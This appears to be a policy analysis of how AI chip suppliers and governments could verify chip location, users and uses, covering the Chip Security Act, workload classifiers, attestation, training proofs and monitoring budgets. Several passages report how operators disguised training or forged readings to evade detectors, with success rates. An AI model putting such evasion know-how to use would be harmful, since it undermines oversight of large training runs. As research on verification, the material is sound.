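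If some chips do not report, the supplier could refuse to sell the customer more until it accounts for them. Cutting off supply would not deter a front company set up for one purchase. A supplier could go further and design chips that stop working unless they report. A fault in the landmark servers could then shut down a hospital's machines, and few customers would want to give a supplier that power.

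### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in May 2025 that would require advanced AI chips to be equipped with location verification before they are exported. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to put the requirement in place, according to Legis1. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversions, and the department would study further security measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

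A July 2025 draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed several methods the Commerce Department could accept: a timing test with landmark servers, regular audits at the customer's site, or certificates from an American company that it still had secure control of its chips. A version based on audits would change current practice much less than one based on timing, since Nvidia already visits customers.

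The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald describe the vote as unanimous. In July, unnamed sources expected the Senate to include the bill in its version of the annual defence policy act, according to *Tech* (2026), an item from Senator Banks's office. In mid-November it was still one of three chip-security bills that senators might include, and Congress had not passed it by the end of November.

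The chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill and used to design chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which recounts the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions.

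Foster backs the bill and nobody has confirmed his account, but other evidence supports it. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Google reportedly uses a similar system for its own chips, according to The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports*. Researchers disagree mainly about how long it would take. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of timing tests as high but gives a timeline of two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think that about one year is enough.

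The association has a better case for calling the technology untested than for calling it "infeasible". Nobody has publicly shown a timing test working on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to defeat it. Nvidia itself now offers to verify chips' locations for government audits, which makes the claim of infeasibility much harder to defend. But Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether its software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

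Nvidia also has a commercial reason to be careful about what it says, because a company that hopes to sell in China would not want to advertise that the US government could ask where its chips are. In July 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the company's H20 chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

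### What a perfect location test would miss

A supplier that could see the exact position of every chip at all times would have seen the Gigabyte rack leave Malaysia, and nobody could have fooled it with replicas. Smuggling to China would be much harder to hide, and the export-control cases suggest that this would be a large improvement.

Location checks would help less with enforcing a safety condition against resale, since a rack can change owners without moving. A supplier might also investigate many harmless moves, because companies move machines to new buildings for ordinary reasons.

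A map of chip locations would be almost useless for enforcing a ban on renting to unnamed users. INF Tech, in Shanghai, rented Blackwell racks that were in Indonesia, where their owner was supposed to have them.

The supplier could use the map of chip locations to find every site with enough chips for a large training run, so it would at least know where to ask questions. It still couldn't tell what the chips were doing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, presents this as a privacy protection because the software would not reveal what models the chips are training. A supplier that sets a safety condition on large training runs would need that information to check whether customers were meeting it.

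## Checking what chips are used for

Suppose the neocloud in Johor rents 4,000 chips to one tenant. Without opening the tenant's files, it can see how many chips the tenant has and for how long, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. From these measurements, the neocloud can often tell whether the tenant is doing a large training run or serving a finished model, but it can't tell what the model is for.

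### What an operator can read without opening files

Cloud companies already collect most of these signals to bill customers and keep machines running, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which draws on six interviews with providers. Their tools are also improving. In October 2026, Nvidia launched Minerva, which combines readings from an operator's chips, network and storage with a map of the jobs running on them (Rojas, *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets*, 2026).

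Power use during training rises and falls in a recognisable rhythm because thousands of chips have to work in step. Each chip processes its share of a batch of data, then the chips exchange results and update the model. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the chips draw more power while they compute than while they exchange results. A chatbot service answers requests that arrive at irregular times, so its power use usually has no steady rhythm.

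| Signal | Large training run | Serving a finished model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | Thousands on one job | Often many small groups, each running its own copy of the model |
| Duration | Weeks or months at a fairly constant load | Indefinite, with a load that follows demand |
| Power draw | Regular cycle of about a second | Irregular |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy and repetitive, across the whole cluster | Mostly within each small group |
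| Traffic with the internet | Little | Steady flow of requests and answers |

No single signal is enough to tell whether chips are being used to train a model. For example, when a company uses a finished model to summarise millions of stored documents, its chips may run steadily for days with little internet traffic, as they might during training.

The number of chips and hours also limits how large a training run can be. Even at their full 16-bit speed, 4,000 H100s could complete only about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The neocloud could therefore rule out a run of 10^26 operations on those chips alone, but not one split among several cloud companies.

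A bare-metal tenant could tamper with readings from software on the server, so the neocloud would have to rely on equipment outside the server, such as power meters and network switches.

### How well classifiers work against disguise

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. They ran 162 kinds of work on nine models of Nvidia chip, in machines ranging from a laptop to servers with eight B200s, and recorded nine built-in readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. A program that learned from labelled examples identified AI training with 98.2% accuracy.

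The program raised false alarms in about 3% of its checks on other work. An operator that checked an honest tenant every half-minute for three and a half days would make about 10,000 checks and get roughly 300 false alarms. It would have to ignore isolated alarms and act only on a sustained pattern, which is practical when the training run it is looking for lasts months.

Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training using 20 families of methods over five rounds, retraining the program after each round. To imitate a new trick, they left one family out of the program's examples and tested it on that family. The program still recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together. It did worst against an evader who had studied its inner workings, catching only 43% to 87% of disguises that were not in its examples.

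An operator can deceive outsiders by forging built-in readings or replaying old ones. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a way to avoid this problem, using a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, Gargiulo and Kulp could tell training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models missing from the examples.

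The detector caught at least 99% of training under three of four disguises. The fourth used a light form of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, and the detector caught it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a check for the brief dip in power when a model is updated raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A frontier developer slowed by that much would need roughly 19,000 to 46,000 Blackwell chips for the 90-day run that otherwise takes 14,000.

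Both detectors learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded an operator's permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. This method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted serving on one H200, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be harmless. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work, the detector can also miss later training with no sign of failure. Kimpson did not test the light fine-tuning that had been hardest to detect in the earlier experiments.

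Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one power meter for a whole facility could detect training, which would take less equipment than a probe on every chip. In their simulation, two readings a second were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small real experiment, that disguise also required 93% more computing power to reach the same result.

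The facility meter would suit a condition on large training runs best, because outsiders could install it without touching the chips. But it is the least proven of these methods, since nobody has published a test on a real data centre. An operator could also install batteries that smooth out the rhythm in power use, perhaps only because the electricity grid needs it. Inspectors would then have to put a meter between the batteries and the chips.

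US export controls provide little evidence about how well chip use can be checked. The November 2026 rule exempts recommender systems, and a cloud company applying that exemption would have to distinguish training a recommender from training a language model. None of these experiments tried to make a distinction that fine.

### What the supplier would need from the operator

A chip supplier has no meter in the building in Johor and no access to its network switches. But through Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia receives some of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, so it might be able to build a similar classifier for customers that run the service. It would need frequent enough readings and some assurance that the operator had not forged them.

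Even a classifier that perfectly identified what each chip was doing would not show who the tenant is or which chips are working on the same model. The operator has both facts in its billing and scheduling records. To enforce a condition on large training runs, a supplier could ask the operator for a one-line report on each large job, such as "Tenant A, 12,000 B200s, 61 days, probably training." The supplier could then estimate that the run used about 6 × 10^25 operations.

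A supplier that received such lines from every neocloud could notice a developer splitting a run among several of them, which no single neocloud can do. But the operators would be reporting on their own best customers, so the supplier would need occasional audits to know whether they left anyone out. Nvidia has not announced any such requirement. On November 30 it promised more oversight of how its technology is "sold, deployed and accessed", which does not cover what people do with it.

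### Confidential computing and attestation

Some tenants don't want even the cloud company to see their work. Confidential computing encrypts their data with keys that the operator never has. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), with recent chips the processor and accelerators form one protected area, and the hardware encrypts the model, requests and answers as they move between them.

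Confidential computing on Nvidia's earlier H100 left the chip's own memory and the direct links between chips unencrypted. Blackwell closes these gaps, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). In September 2025, only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s with confidential computing switched on.

Confidential computing uses encryption to hide a customer's software and data from the cloud operator, but the operator can still see how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how much power the chips draw. An operator that rents out bare-metal servers would lose little visibility, because it could not read its customers' files anyway. The operator of a managed training service would lose more, because it could otherwise inspect both the software and the data.

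The same hardware can also reveal something to an outsider, if the tenant agrees. In attestation, a chip proves what software it is running:

1. When the protected area starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software loaded into it. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with the chip's secret key.
3. The outsider checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has already examined.

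If the fingerprints match, the outsider knows which program started, without seeing the program's data. A supplier could approve a training program that counts its own operations and stops at a limit, but nobody appears to offer one today. The daily identity check in Fleet Intelligence is a narrower kind of attestation, because it covers the chip's internal software and not the tenant's software.

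If the approved program can run any code that a user sends it later, the fingerprint stays the same whatever the user does, so it doesn't show what the chip is used for. The outsider also has to trust Nvidia's design, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. This need for trust is less of a problem when the outsider is Nvidia itself than when it is a foreign government.

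### Proving facts about a training run

Attestation identifies a program, but a safety condition may depend on what happened over months of training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check this, and much of the later work on the problem builds on it. (Chinchilla is a language model.) A chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could later collect a snapshot and ask the developer to prove which run produced it. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could train on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

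No supplier is known to have put Shavit's snapshots into its chips, but researchers have since built part of the record-keeping. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records a fingerprint of the model before and after every update, along with a fingerprint of the data used. The software then repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that they give the recorded result. If a developer faked 300 updates, the software would have about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of them.

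The system made training at most 19% slower on a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). At that rate, a 90-day run would take up to 107 days. Frontier models are far larger, and Liu and Sharma tested their system on only two chips. They also assume that the developer can't break into scrambled software running on its own machines. That is a strong assumption if the developer has good engineers and a reason to cheat.

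A zero-knowledge proof doesn't need that assumption. It is a mathematical certificate that a computation followed stated rules, and anyone can check it without seeing the model or the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a 2025 proposal, uses such proofs to check whether fine-tuning drew on a declared data source and followed a declared policy.

Proofs of training take a long time to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of light fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A modest job of 10,000 steps would therefore need about three weeks of proving, and proving a whole frontier training run this way would be infeasible.

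*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of that work by proving the finished model's test score. The developer commits to a fixed version of the model, an auditor chooses the test inputs, and the developer proves that version's score on them. Xia and colleagues report that the proof for one 512-token text (a few hundred words) took about 131 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model, regardless of how long the model was trained.

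All these proofs concern a run that the developer has admitted to, so they can't show that there was no other run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device for checking chip use. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and fingerprint all the traffic. An auditor could later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting this. A hidden training run could still take place, but its owner would struggle to get the finished model out of the data centre.

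| Method | How far it has got |
| --- | --- |
| Classifying work from built-in readings | Tested on up to eight chips at once |
| Probe on a chip's power cables | Tested on one chip |
| Power meter for a whole facility | Simulated |
| Attestation of software | Available in Nvidia's chips, but not yet used to enforce a limit on training |
| Training record with random repeats | Built and tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
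| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Built, at about 1,000 times the cost of the work |
| Snapshots saved by the chip | On paper |
| Fingerprints of all data-centre traffic | On paper |

### Which conditions someone could check

A ban on training above a set size without safety tests is the easiest of three plausible conditions to check, because large training runs leave many traces. The cloud company can use its billing records to calculate the most computing a customer could have used, and it can look for the pattern of activity typical of training. Training would be harder to recognise when the model generates its own practice answers, because that part of the work looks like running a finished model for users. A developer that owns its data centres would have to report its own use, unless it let outsiders install a meter.

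Someone else would have to check the tests. An independent evaluator could test a partly trained version of the model and record its fingerprint, and a training record like Liu and Sharma's could show that the developer continued from that version. The supplier would then need only the operator's figure for size and the evaluator's confirmation. A proof like *zkLLMPoT*'s could confirm a score without revealing the model, but a fixed score can't replace the days evaluators often spend trying to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour.

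A ban on removing safeguards would be much harder to enforce, because removing them takes so little computation. Fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 million tokens, that is 4 × 10^18 operations, or about three hours on one H100. This is one part in 24 million of the large training run, so no threshold based on size would catch it. Kimpson's method might detect that a chip meant only for serving had done some training, but it could not distinguish training that removes safeguards from training that teaches the model Portuguese.

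The model's developer can best check this condition, as long as it keeps the model on its own servers. It can inspect customers' fine-tuning data and test the resulting model. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can change it on chips that no supplier monitors. A company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had fine-tuned a model only on approved data, but a company that wanted to remove safeguards would not produce one.

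Chips give almost no sign of a cyberattack. A model that looks for flaws in a program draws the same power whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. An AI company that serves its own model can read the requests and refuse suspicious ones, although the user's purpose may still be unclear. It could also use attestation to show an outsider that an approved filter was running. If a tenant runs its own model on rented servers, only the tenant sees the requests. The cloud company might learn of an attack afterwards, if a victim traces it to one of the company's internet addresses. The company's records could then identify the tenant.

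### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers have good reasons to object to monitoring. A frontier model is worth a great deal to a competitor, and users' requests can include medical or legal secrets. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their nine readings show only the physical effects of the computation, not the model, the training data or the program.

That reply is weaker for faster instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and some of its parameters. Other researchers have reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model were active. An inspector's probe could therefore be used for spying. One remedy is to use a slower instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, and the simulated facility meter needs only two readings a second.

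Customers may object even to a report that contains only a name, a number of chips and a duration. If a developer suddenly rents 12,000 chips, its rivals would like to know, and Nvidia, which would receive the report, develops AI models too. The cloud company also has reason to keep its customer list from a supplier that could approach those customers directly. An independent auditor could receive the reports instead and tell the supplier only whether each large run had met the condition. The supplier doesn't need the other details to decide whether to keep selling.

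Privacy and reliability still conflict. Built-in readings reveal little about a customer's work, but the operator can forge them. A probe on each chip is much harder to fool, but it can reveal more, and inspectors need access to the machines. The facility meter could be a reasonable compromise if it works outside a simulation, since the operator does not control it and it is too slow to pick up much about any one model.

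## What monitoring would cost

For a fleet of 100,000 chips, checking location would probably cost around $10 million a year, or about $100 per chip. Adding checks on who uses the chips and what for might bring that to $450 per chip, a little over 1% of the price of a new one. These figures are based partly on published estimates and partly on assumptions. A delay of a few weeks in deploying the chips would cost more than a year of checks.

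### Published estimates

The location test is the cheapest part. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The system would need at most several dozen landmark servers. Each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though IAPS calls these server costs "extremely tentative".

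A later IAPS estimate is much higher, at 100 to 500 servers costing roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The difference may be partly because the cheaper system only has to show that a chip is outside a restricted country, while the more expensive one puts servers near the world's main data centres. The operator could rent servers from cloud companies instead of installing them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out.

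In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups told Congress that tracking could "come at too great a cost". The price of tracking servers can't be the main reason for this objection, since even 500 would cost about 0.01% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue. Delays and lost foreign sales could cost far more.

The official estimate for the Chip Security Act covers only a small part of the bill's cost. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year, or $12 million between 2026 and 2031. CBO also expects the bill's private-sector mandate to cost less than $214 million a year, which is a legal threshold. The mandate covers only requests for information from companies that don't need an export licence. CBO does not count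 the security checks that exporters must carry out to get a licence as a mandate, so its estimate leaves out the cost of the location checks and audits themselves. BIS gave no cost figure when it announced the remote-access rule of November 2026.

BIS's own budget is a better guide to the cost of inspectors. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's funding from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 to 669. That is about $450,000 per position, including offices, travel and equipment. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the request includes $151.9 million for 290 new agents and at least 40 more officers abroad, or about $460,000 each.

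BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas when Kessler testified in July 2026, and it wants 65. A year earlier it had 12, and their only post in Southeast Asia was Singapore, according to BIS (2025).

### A budget for 100,000 chips

The hypothetical fleet below has 100,000 chips at 40 sites, all run by cloud companies. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, it would cost $4 billion. The price was similar in a smuggling deal that AI Frontiers describes, which involved more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million, or about $37,500 each.

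A site visit would cost about $30,000. Two inspectors would each spend five days on travel, inspection and the report, which comes to about $20,000 of staff time at BIS's rates. Flights and technicians to test machines are budgeted at another $10,000. Each site would get two visits a year.

The cost of identity checks depends on the number of tenants. The budget assumes 2,000, who rent 50 chips each on average. Banks commonly spend a few thousand dollars on checking a corporate customer, and the budget allows $5,000 per tenant because tracing owners through offshore companies takes time. One tenant in 20 needs a deeper investigation.

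| Item | Calculation | Cost per year | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Location** | | | |
| Landmark servers | 100 at $25,000 | $2.5m | IAPS's higher estimate |
| Software upkeep | Lump sum | $1.0m | Assumption |
| Staff who follow up silent chips | 5 at $240,000 | $1.2m | Pay from CBO, number assumed |
| Site visits | 80 at $30,000 | $2.4m | Partly from BIS's budget |
| Data-centre staff who install software and host visits | 10 at $240,000 | $2.4m | Pay from CBO, number assumed |
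| **User identity** | | | |
| Routine customer checks | 2,000 at $5,000 | $10.0m | Assumption |
| Investigations of doubtful customers | 100 at $50,000 | $5.0m | Assumption |
| Outside audits of customer records | 40 at $50,000 | $2.0m | Assumption |
| **Use** | | | |
| Power meters | 40 at $250,000, over five years | $2.0m | Assumption |
| Analysts | 10 at $240,000 | $2.4m | Pay from CBO, number assumed |
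| Data-centre staff who report large jobs | 40 at $240,000 | $9.6m | Pay from CBO, number assumed |
| Outside audits of large training runs | 10 at $500,000 | $5.0m | Assumption |

The three levels then cost:

| Level | Total per year | Per chip per year | Share of chip's price per year | Share over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location only | $9.5m | $95 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Location and user identity | $26.5m | $265 | 0.7% | 3.3% |
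| Location, identity and use | $45.5m | $455 | 1.1% | 5.7% |

Most of the money would go on staff. Servers, software and meters would cost $5.5 million, about an eighth of the cost of the full programme. The estimates for monitoring use are the least reliable, because nobody has yet run such a programme and facility meters have worked only in simulation. They also leave out safety tests of the models themselves, which the developer would need anyway to meet a condition on large training runs.

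The number of tenants affects these direct costs most. With 10,000 tenants instead of 2,000, the identity checks would cost another $60 million and the full programme would come to about $1,055 per chip. A supplier could avoid most of that by asking for full checks only on tenants with, say, 500 chips or more, of which the whole fleet could have at most 200. But a developer could then avoid the full checks by splitting its rental into smaller ones.

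### Why delays cost more than checks

The most important assumption is missing from the table, because the budget supposes that monitoring never keeps a chip idle. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a chip in constant use earns about $17,500 a year, or $336 a week. If the checks held up a new fleet, the first-year cost of the full programme would look like this:

| Delay before the chips start work | Lost rental income per chip | Monitoring plus delay, per chip | Share of chip's price |
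| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $455 | 1% |
| One week | $336 | $791 | 2% |
| One month | $1,460 | $1,915 | 5% |
| Six months | $8,760 | $9,215 | 23% |

This somewhat overstates the loss. An idle chip uses no electricity, and its owner can run it for longer at the end of its life, although by then it will rent for much less. Slowing a chip down has the same effect as leaving it idle. The training-record software that Liu and Sharma built slowed training by up to 19%. At this rental price, a 19% slowdown would cost about $3,300 per chip per year, seven times the cost of the full monitoring programme.

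A supplier could avoid most delays by delivering first and checking afterwards. This suits location software, which the owner can install once the machines are running. But if the supplier checked customers only after delivery, it would give up its best chance to refuse a doubtful buyer. A reasonable compromise would be to approve a cloud company once, ship its later orders without waiting, and hold back only orders that are unusually large or come from a company with a new owner.

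Uncertainty about licensing burdened companies in November 2026. Cloud companies with large Chinese tenants had 90 days to get a licence, but an executive at one of them complained that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply, according to TechSpot. Rudometkin, the server seller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

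Lenders reacted before BIS published the rule. Banking executives told Teoh that about half the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. One of them said that once the United States starts investigating a company, "no lender will touch you". In the same week YTL Power, whose group runs data centres in Malaysia, lost about RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed.

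After the rule, about $500 million of credit for a project by Aolani, the Singapore cloud company, was reportedly halted. At $40,000 per chip, that money would have bought 12,500 chips. If the project started six months late, it would miss about $110 million in rental income before expenses, while full monitoring of those chips would cost less than $6 million a year.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos, Patel and Sherman write in *No Red Flags* (2026), published in the firm's newsletter, that suppliers and investors are "putting the brakes on anything related to China". The government wanted much of this loss, because the rule exists to stop large rentals to Chinese companies, so not all of it is a cost of checking customers.

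A safety condition would probably cause much smaller losses of this kind, since it would not exclude a whole country and most tenants would never train a model large enough for the condition to apply. But lenders dislike uncertainty, and they might well hold back again if a supplier announced a condition without saying how a buyer could meet it or how long approval would take.

Some customers might also leave because they dislike being monitored. If buyers of 1% of the fleet chose a rival's chips, the supplier would lose $40 million in sales. At an assumed profit of 70 cents per dollar of sales before overheads, that is $28 million in lost profit, slightly more than a year of location and identity checks would cost. Transformer describes a fear that tracking could push foreign buyers towards Huawei, though it adds that Huawei's chips are still far behind. Data-centre companies told Teoh's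 sources that demand still exceeds supply, so for now another buyer would take the chips and the supplier would lose little.

### How far 150 random checks go

Inspectors don't have to find every chip. Suppose 2% of the fleet is missing and they pick serial numbers at random from a complete list. Each pick has a 98% chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that 150 picks all do so is 0.98 multiplied by itself 150 times, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap:

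chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of checks)

The size of the fleet hardly matters. The chance is 96% for 1,000 chips and 95% for a million. What matters is the share that is missing:

| Share of chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
| --- | --- |
| 14% | 20 |
| 2% | about 150 |
| 0.5% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The first row would apply if someone had taken 14,000 Blackwells, enough for the 90-day training run described earlier, from this one fleet. If those chips instead came from all the buyers of the roughly 2.7 million chips Nvidia sells in a quarter, they would make up about 0.5% of the total. Around 600 checks would still probably find at least one, so sampling looks inexpensive on these figures alone.

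One missing chip doesn't prove much, however, because some chips are always broken, in transit or in the wrong rack. If inspectors fail to find three chips out of 150, the true share missing could plausibly be from 0.4% to 6%, or between 400 and 6,000 chips in this fleet. They would need a larger sample to tell these ordinary gaps from a serious loss, and somebody would have to follow up each missing chip.

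Travel is another problem, because a random sample of 150 chips would on average include chips from 39 of the 40 sites. Visiting five sites and checking 30 chips at each would be cheaper, but if all 2,000 missing chips had come from one site, inspectors who chose five sites at random would have only a one-in-eight chance of visiting it. Inspectors can sample randomly from all 40 sites without going to every one by testing chips' locations over the internet or asking for particular chips to be sent in.

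The calculation fails if the owner chooses which chips the inspectors see. An owner who has lost 2,000 chips still has 98,000, and can show the inspectors 150 of those every time. Partial control also weakens inspections. If two days' notice lets the owner bring back four out of five missing chips, only 0.4% of the fleet is missing during the inspection, and the inspectors' chance of finding a gap falls from 95% to 45%.

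It also fails if the inspectors sample from the owner's own list, as in the earlier example of the neocloud that declared only seven of its ten racks. They can't pick a chip that isn't on the list, however many they check.

A supplier therefore needs the server makers' records before sampling is worth paying for. Compiling a list of 100,000 serial numbers should be cheap, since the server makers already keep them, but the makers would have to agree to share their customers' names.

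### Cooperative buyers and buyers who hide

Checking an honest cloud company costs little because its staff install the software, answer questions about chips that don't respond, and open the right racks. In the budget above, the two visits and the staff time for location checks cost $120,000 a year at each site, or $48 per chip.

A company that hides chips makes every check more expensive. According to BIS, its agents handled an average of 23 cases each in 2025, while agents doing comparable work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically had six to ten. At $450,000 per position, BIS spends about $20,000 a year on the average case, and would spend $45,000 to $75,000 at the other agencies' workloads. But tracing a large company's chips through several countries could easily occupy five investigators for two years, which would cost $4.5 million, almost half as much as a year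 of location checks on the whole invented fleet.

Because a supplier has no power to seize records, it would probably pay more than a government for the same result, or get less for the same money.

The cost of investigating the largest buyers would be easy to justify. Megaspeed, for example, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and a $4.5 million investigation would have cost about 0.1% of that.

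IAPS distinguishes users who are very worried about getting caught from those who have a strong reason to cheat anyway. Weak checks are enough for the first group, which includes companies that depend on a good reputation with regulators, but they are nearly useless against the second. For example, someone can fake a GPS position with about $200 of equipment. IAPS argues that the timing test would still make cheating harder for determined users, because they would have to build a way to fake replies, keep it running and avoid mistakes.

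It makes sense for a supplier to spend more on monitoring some buyers than others. It could run automatic location tests on every chip and make routine visits to known companies, then spend heavily on investigating the few buyers whose purchases don't fit their cash, electricity supply or customers. If it spent the same amount on every chip, most of the money would go on visits to honest data centres, leaving very little for investigation.

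Investigations would probably take up less of the budget under a safety condition than under export controls, because fewer buyers would have a strong reason to hide.

### Who would pay

If each company paid for the work it did, the cloud companies would pay $27.0 million of the $45.5 million for staff to host visits, check tenants and report large jobs. The supplier would pay the other $18.5 million for servers, software, meters, analysts, visits and outside auditors. The supplier's share is just under 0.5% of what it received for the chips, and it would recur each year.

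Cloud companies would try to pass their share of the cost on to tenants. Even if tenants ended up paying for the whole programme, the price of a chip-hour would rise only from $2.00 to about $2.05. Most tenants, including those training frontier models, would hardly notice.

Monitoring would cost small cloud companies more per chip. A visit costs about the same whether a hall holds 500 chips or 5,000, so visits and staff time for location checks would cost about $240 per chip at a 500-chip site, five times the average. The supplier could visit small sites less often or pay for those visits itself. It could also exempt small sites, but then a developer could spread its work over many of them.

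Governments tend to leave companies to bear the costs of checking. BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires the buyer to apply "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures, and a third-party laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, according to BIS. The exporter must also give the government a list of remote users in China and several other countries.

A good argument for the state paying more is that the benefits of safer AI development would go to the public rather than to the supplier. But BIS could not afford it on its present budget. Nvidia sells the equivalent of 27 such fleets in a quarter. Location checks on all of them would cost about $165 million a year, compared with $122 million for all of the BIS enforcement unit's work in fiscal 2026. The visits alone would need nearly 100 full-time inspectors, while BIS hopes to have 65 officials overseas.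 The $165 million is about 0.15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for one quarter.

Fines could cover some of the government's costs. Kessler told Congress that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, well above the enforcement unit's budget. But a few large cases can account for most of the total, and the settlements Kessler described involved chipmaking equipment, design software and electronics for cars. CBO expects the Chip Security Act to produce less than $500,000 in extra penalties and other savings over ten years. A supplier enforcing its own condition couldn't fine anyone, but its contracts could require a buyer that broke the rules to pay for the investigation.

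Whoever pays an auditor can influence what the auditor looks for. A cloud company that hires its own auditor will prefer one that finishes quickly and finds nothing, and a supplier has a similar conflict of interest when it hires the auditor for a large customer. A cloud company could instead pay a fixed fee per chip into a fund, and an independent body could choose the auditors and the sites. The supplier could collect the fee with the price of the chip, when the buyer is most willing to pay. At $455 a year for five years, the fee would add $2,275 to the price of a $40,000 chip.

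## Whether a condition that cannot be checked can be enforced

A supplier might well be tempted to announce a safety condition and never check whether buyers obey it, because the announcement would cost almost nothing and skipping the checks would save the cost of monitoring.

### An announcement that loses no sales

Suppose a chip supplier announces that it will stop selling to any developer that does a large training run without safety tests. The announcement gets good press, and some politicians decide that a law can wait. Buyers accept the clause in their contracts because they know the supplier can't see what they train. Some do the tests and others don't. The supplier hears of no breaches, so it never has to refuse an order, and after a year it can truthfully say that it knows of none.

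Outsiders could learn very little from that clean record. Suppose the supplier has 50 large customers, five of them skip the tests, and the supplier has a 2% chance of hearing about each breach within the year. The chance that it hears of none is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. That chance would be only slightly higher, at 100%, if all 50 customers had done the tests.

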